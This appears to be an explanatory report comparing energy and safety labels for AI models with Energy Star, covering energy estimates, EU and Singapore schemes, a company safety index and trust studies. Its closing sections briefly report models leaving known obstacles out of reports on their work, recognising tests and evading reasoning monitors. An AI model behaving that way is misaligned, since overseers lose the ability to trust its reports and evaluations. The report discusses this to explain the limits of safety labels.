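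CLEER's estimates suggest that the energy used for the same task can vary more than 30-fold between models. Large models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol use nearly four times as much on average as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra. The type of use matters about as much as the choice of model. A typical session with an agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.

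The group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This finding is compatible with Google's 33-fold improvement because CLEER compares models on the same number of tokens, whereas Google's median also reflects which model serves the typical prompt and how busy the machines are.

Much of the uncertainty comes from matching closed models to open ones. A closed model may perform like an open one because it is about the same size, or because its maker runs a larger model on more or newer chips. The group also calibrates its estimates against the few figures that companies have disclosed, so agreement with those figures is not independent confirmation. The comparison also uses the same number of tokens for every model (Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*), so it doesn't account for some models generating much more text than others. Given these uncertainties,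 a fourfold average difference between large and light models is more credible than a small difference between two rivals.

Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that he hopes companies that disagree with the estimates will publish data to correct them. Until they do, CLEER can help buyers, but it cannot do what the Energy Star threshold did for refrigerators, because a company would get no credit for efficiency gains that outsiders cannot observe.

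### Does anyone check the claims?

The conditions largely hold for open models, since anyone with the right hardware can repeat the test. Makers of closed models vouch for their own results, which Hugging Face says "meets the typical bar for energy efficiency ratings". Much of Energy Star worked that way before 2011, but the label now requires third-party certification.

The project's container checks that the test runs on an H100, which rules out one way to cheat. It cannot show that the tested model is the one customers get, or that the company has not changed the model since the test.

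The risk is small for now because a good score brings no rebates and few sales, but it would grow if large buyers began to require scores. Independent testing seems feasible if somebody pays for it, because an outside laboratory could run the same container on the company's premises without taking a copy of the model.

### Do buyers see the label and gain from it?

Hugging Face offers a sample tender question that buyers can use to ask suppliers for an AI Energy Score or an equivalent rating. It also offers a sample contract clause under which a material deviation from the disclosed score may count as a breach. Customers of a hosted service would find this clause hard to enforce because they cannot see how much electricity the service uses. There is also little sign of uptake so far, as the *AI Energy Score* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists no use cases.

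A household pays for its refrigerator's electricity, but the user of a hosted chatbot pays a subscription, a price per token or nothing at all. The company running the data centre pays the electricity bill, so it already has a reason to use less. Some of that cost reaches the customer through the price. The Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons, so a buyer who looks only at price will usually choose the lower-energy model, and a label would help in the remaining cases.

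The electricity used for AI also costs most buyers little. Garland and Heneghan estimate that AI use at an Australian university with 20,000 students takes about 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1. At 11.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Houde's refrigerator study, 17.3 megawatt-hours would cost less than $2,000.

People may still care about energy they do not pay for, and Klesel and Messer tested this with 365 people in the UK. Participants chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. The weaker model was chosen by 4.7% when they saw only those stars, and by 39.3% when an energy label based on the EU's also gave the stronger model an F and the weaker one a B.

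That is a large effect, but the conditions favoured it. The label appeared next to the choice, the grades differed sharply, and participants were being paid for a short task, so a poor answer mattered little to them. The AI Energy Score appears on a leaderboard that most chatbot users will never visit. Studies such as *Small is Sufficient* (2025) calculate how much energy people could save by switching to smaller models, but they assume that people switch and do not observe whether they do.

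In the same experiment, people who had chosen the efficient model were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower, even though both fictional models were really GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Participants chose their own model, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who picks the efficient one. If the effect is real, companies have a reason to keep energy labels out of their model menus.

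### Does efficiency lower total use?

When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people may then use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. This matters little for refrigerators, which run all day anyway, but people can easily use AI models more by sending more queries, asking for longer answers or leaving agents running.

In Garland and Heneghan's scenario of heavy AI use in 2030, the same university would need 287.4 megawatt-hours a year at today's efficiency. An eightfold improvement would cut that to 35.9, still twice the 2026 figure. Keeping energy use at its current level would take about a 17-fold improvement. Oviedo and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They calculate that a service with a billion queries a day needs 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily, or 1.7 if a tenth of the queries are long, and that foreseeable efficiency gains could reduce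 the higher figure to 0.8.

Neither calculation shows a rebound, though. A rebound is only the growth in use that efficiency causes, and both calculations assume growth whatever its cause. If a label halved the energy per task and people responded by doing 30% more tasks, total energy use would still fall by 35%. People would have to respond by doing twice as many tasks to cancel the saving.

Klesel and Messer found that people who chose the efficient model did not write more or longer prompts, but their sample was too small to detect a modest difference, and both models were free to participants. The size of the rebound for AI is therefore still unknown. A label could reduce electricity use compared with what it would otherwise have been, which is also how EPA calculates Energy Star's savings, but it is unlikely to reduce AI's total consumption while use grows this fast.

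### What governments require

Energy Star had government backing from the start. The closest equivalent for AI is in the EU, whose AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption. *VERA* (2026), a paper on a tool for assessing AI systems against the Act, explains that the Act also calls for technical standards on reporting resource use and includes environmental sustainability in voluntary codes of conduct. The Green Software Foundation points out that the Act does not require providers to measure their actual carbon emissions.

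This documentation is for regulators, who can request it, so it does not give buyers a figure to compare. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, includes a form for the documentation. On the form, companies report the energy used in training but the amount of computation used in inference, which cannot be converted to watt-hours without knowing the hardware and how the company runs it.

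In April 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on measuring AI's energy use, partly to help design a possible official label, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation closed in May, and the Commission has not proposed a label for models. In October, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the subject and urged the Commission to meet the AI Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)).

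The Commission has moved faster on data centres. In September it adopted a rating scheme for those above 500 kilowatts, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and Council, and it expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The grades run from A to G, as on appliances (CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*). The grades cover the building and its resources, so an A-rated data centre could still run an inefficient AI model.

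Garland and Heneghan say language models urgently need standard energy ratings, and they list what companies would have to disclose to make the ratings meaningful. Each figure should be identified as a mean or a median and come with the task, the length of the input and output, the type of model and hardware, how busy the machines were, and which equipment the measurement covers. Buyers should also consider the quality of the answers, since a model can look efficient because it writes less. The AI Energy Score already publishes its tasks, its hardware and what it measures. The most useful additions would be the length of each model's answers and a minimum standard of quality. The project could provide both for open models without waiting for a company or a government.

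## Proposals to label AI systems for safety

Several governments and research groups have proposed a safety label for AI, a mark or grade meant to show buyers or the public how safe a system is. Few took the idea from Energy Star, and the AI Energy Score rates only energy use.

The clearest argument for copying Energy Star comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy. Its *Market Development* (2024), part of a longer report on holding AI developers accountable, suggested that governments or private bodies could certify AI systems as trustworthy. It offered two models, Energy Star and LEED, a green-building certificate with four levels. The agency pointed to existing technical standards for the tests, and said certified companies might get some protection from liability if Congress allowed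 it. It did not settle who should run such a scheme, and it warned that a certifier would struggle to win public confidence. It cited research on police technology, which found that many people trust neither the police nor big technology companies, so a private certifier would have to show how it reaches its decisions.

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, uses film ratings as its main model and mentions Energy Star only in passing. It suggests that AI systems could be rated by an independent panel of experts or by an industry coalition like the one that sets security rules for payment cards. Most other proposed labels draw on the EU's energy label, food and medicine packaging, or school reports.

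### Grades from A to G

The AI Ethics Impact Group, brought together by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, produced the earliest detailed design. Its report, published by Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), proposed a label inspired by the EU energy label and a way of turning abstract values into something an assessor can check. The assessor divides a value such as transparency into criteria. Each criterion has indicators, and each indicator has observables, the facts that decide the result. For example, transparency might include a criterion on training data, with whether the developer has recorded where the data came from as an indicator and the completeness of those records as the observable. The label does not depend on how a customer uses the system, so the customer has to decide what grade a particular use requires.

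VDE turned the idea into a standard and label in April 2022, according to *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023). The specification, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Safety is not one of these values, though reliability comes close. A product gets a separate grade from A to G for each value, and the label deliberately resembles the energy label, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV Süd helped write the specification, along with university institutes and civil society experts. A company can grade its own product or ask an outside body to do it.

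The consortium meant the specification partly as material for the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act. Few people seem to have noticed it as a consumer label. When Singapore discussed labels for AI products in May 2026, a news report still described them as a global first. EDPB's *AI Auditing* (2024) separately proposes "algo-scores", which also draw on the EU energy label. It came out through an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

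### Singapore's information card

In July 2024, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced that the government would issue safety guidelines for generative AI, similar to the safety and testing information on consumer products (Damazo-Santos, 2024, *Singapore to introduce transparency, testing guidelines for generative AI*). The guidelines were to set a common baseline for companies that develop models and those that build apps on them (Zhu, 2024, *Singapore to strengthen AI governance for a more business-supportive ecosystem*).

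By May 2026 Teo was discussing "nutrition labels" with technology companies. These would tell people the right and wrong ways to use an AI product, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026). She said the scheme might be voluntary at first, and that the government would see how well the labels worked before deciding what to do next.

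The result, in July 2026, was a "chatbot info card". It covers what a chatbot can and cannot do, the provider's safety and reliability practices, its use of data, and how to report a concern. Teo compared it to a medicine label, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). The provider writes the card and decides how to present it, but users should be able to reach it easily from inside the chatbot. IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, argues in its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* that the public can then hold companies to their stated commitments.

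This scheme is more modest than an energy label. A company can publish a card without passing a test, and the card has no grade for quickly comparing chatbots, whereas even EnergyGuide gives the same kind of figure for every appliance. Singapore is also developing tests and accrediting organisations to evaluate AI products, so later cards could carry independently checked results.

### Report cards for companies

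The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of products. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The index uses American school grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points).

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, each earning a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify that any model is safe to use. The table gives the grades by area for some of the nine companies.

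| Area | Anthropic (1st) | Meta (4th) | Companies in 5th and 6th place | xAI (7th) | Mistral (9th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F, F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C-, C- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D-, D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F, F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F, D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D, D | D | D- |

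The index grades companies whether or not they apply, so they cannot avoid a bad grade by staying out, as they can with the AI Energy Score. However, the reviewers depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, so an open company can earn a better grade than a secretive one with similar safeguards.

Public grades have not stopped companies from lowering their standards. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The companies might have lowered their standards further without the index, but nobody can observe what they would have done, or what refrigerator sales would have been without Energy Star.

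### The Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is the closest test of applying the Energy Star format to security instead of efficiency. It is a voluntary endorsement label for wireless consumer devices that connect to the internet and have sufficient protection against hacking. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) calls it "Energy Star-like".

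The Federal Communications Commission created the framework in March 2024. In September it invited outside organisations to apply to run the programme, with one of them in the lead. It chose the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator and conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer the label, according to a later notice seeking more applicants (FCC, 2026).

In June 2025 the commission paused the programme because UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former senior cybersecurity official in the Biden administration, objected that the government could simply require UL to test devices outside China. She said using UL was the fastest way to improve security, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead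 admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026). CTIA Certification, another administrator, left in August, and UL Solutions withdrew on 19 December.

The commission named the ioXt Alliance as the new lead on 13 April 2026, more than two years after creating the framework. The FCC (2026) said it looked forward to working with the alliance to finalise the programme.

The programme stalled before shoppers had a real chance to pay for better security, so the delay is little evidence of whether they would. It does show how much can depend on the choice of certifier. Energy Star started without routine outside checks, which let in fake products. The Cyber Trust Mark was to have outside administrators from the start, and a dispute over one of them held up the whole programme. An AI safety label would probably face similar disputes, since governments already treat advanced AI as a matter of national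 security.

### How people read a label on AI

The most detailed evidence on AI certification labels comes from Switzerland. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, chosen to match the Swiss population by age and gender. They used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Outside auditors check a product against the criteria, and the label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

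Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, selecting job applicants or approving a loan). On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much they trusted each system and how willing they were to use it. They then read about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time as certified products.

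| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant, with small to medium effects. The label narrowed the gap between high- and low-stakes systems, but people still trusted a certified high-stakes system less than an uncertified low-stakes one. Some of the increase may come from the study's design. The same people gave both ratings within a 15-minute survey about labels, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label.

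A more troubling problem is that the label's criteria include encryption and keeping a service running, but not whether a medical AI gives correct diagnoses. People nevertheless became more willing to rely on the AI in high-stakes uses. Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of those surveyed agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Houde's refrigerator buyers may have made a similar mistake if they took the Energy Star as a sign of general quality.

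A label's wording can also affect how people see a system. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them to judge three situations involving AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but it did not significantly change how people judged the situations. A label that calls a system trustworthy may therefore make people like it more without helping them decide when to rely on it.

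Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about what a label could achieve. Many liked the idea of a central certifying body, but some doubted that ordinary users would understand or care about technical measurements. Several were sceptical of AI in general, which a better label would do little to change.

### Where the energy comparison breaks down

Safety has no unit like the kilowatt-hour, which lets two laboratories measure the same refrigerator and expect to agree. A model may refuse to help hackers but give poor medical advice, or protect private data but mislead its user about work it hasn't finished, and people disagree about how much each failure should count.

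The Future of Life Institute's grades show how much the choice of what to count matters. xAI is seventh overall, but if only risk assessment and safety frameworks counted, it would be fifth, ahead of two companies that did better on current harms. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things, but a single letter grade doesn't show which of them it reflects.

The same difficulty arises within one model. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol before releasing them in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to trick into breaking their rules, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests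 they refuse. Whether they are safer than their predecessor depends on how much weight each result gets.

A second problem is what to compare a model with. A relative scale like the AI Energy Score's would give five stars to the least dangerous models even if all the models were dangerous. A threshold set at the level of the best 25% of models, like Energy Star's, has a similar flaw, since those models would qualify even if none were safe enough. The Future of Life Institute avoids this by not grading on a curve, which is why the best company has only a C+.

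Even an accurate label might not protect the people at risk. An inefficient refrigerator adds to pollution, but it also raises its owner's electricity bill, which gives the owner a reason to choose a better one. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model did not choose the model, and the attacker might prefer one with a low safety grade. Each buyer's energy savings also add to the total, so an energy label that persuades half of all buyers achieves about half of what it could. Persuading most users to choose safer AI models might not prevent the worst misuse, because a single user may be enough to cause great harm.

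Some appliances did better in laboratory tests than at home, and AI models can also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes its approach.

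When a model recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, although it does not necessarily behave worse there. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model could recognise a fixed, public set of questions, like the AI Energy Score's 1,000 queries, especially easily, so a safety label would need tests that change and that developers cannot see in advance.

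Models also change quickly. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, while the Digital Trust Label is valid for three years. A safety grade would have to expire with the version tested, or apply to the company's procedures rather than the model.

### Narrower labels and outside auditors

Supporters of labels can answer some of these objections by proposing a label that covers only one measurable property, such as how often the attack methods on a published list succeed against a model. VDE's separate grades are a step in this direction. The Swiss interviews also support narrow criteria. Eleven of the 12 participants said that the label's definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". The survey suggests that people might mistake a narrow label for a general one, so the label would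 have to name the property it covers.

A fixed pass-or-fail threshold would prevent a model from earning a safety label just for being less unsafe than its competitors. If no model met the threshold, none would get the label. AI companies already use thresholds to classify their models. OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for its hacking ability and "High" for its ability to help improve AI, and says it has applied its strongest safeguards so far. But these thresholds are based on how dangerous a model could be, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached them. A label would need to certify that the safeguards work, which is harder to test.

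Independent auditors could do part of this. The Swiss interviewees insisted that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess, and 23 state attorneys general told the NTIA that certifiers should be open about their methods. Besides testing a model's answers, auditors could examine how the company trained the model and how it monitors the model in use. A model could still recognise a test, but the verdict would depend less on any one result.

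Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The scheme is voluntary, like Energy Star, but it gives buyers no mark or grade to look for. Customers cannot reward a company for a good audit they never hear about, so pressure to keep the promise has to come mainly from the government.

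Some supporters see a voluntary label as a first step towards binding rules, which would also protect people who did not choose the model. Teo has left that possibility open in Singapore, and IMDA suggests that regulators of particular industries could extend its guidelines to other AI applications. The Policing Project at New York University told the NTIA that LEED had given lawmakers an objective standard to base building regulations on. Energy Star's efficiency level for traffic signals also became law, but only after there was an agreed test and products had met the level for years. AI safety does not yet have an agreed test or a similar record of products that meet a standard.
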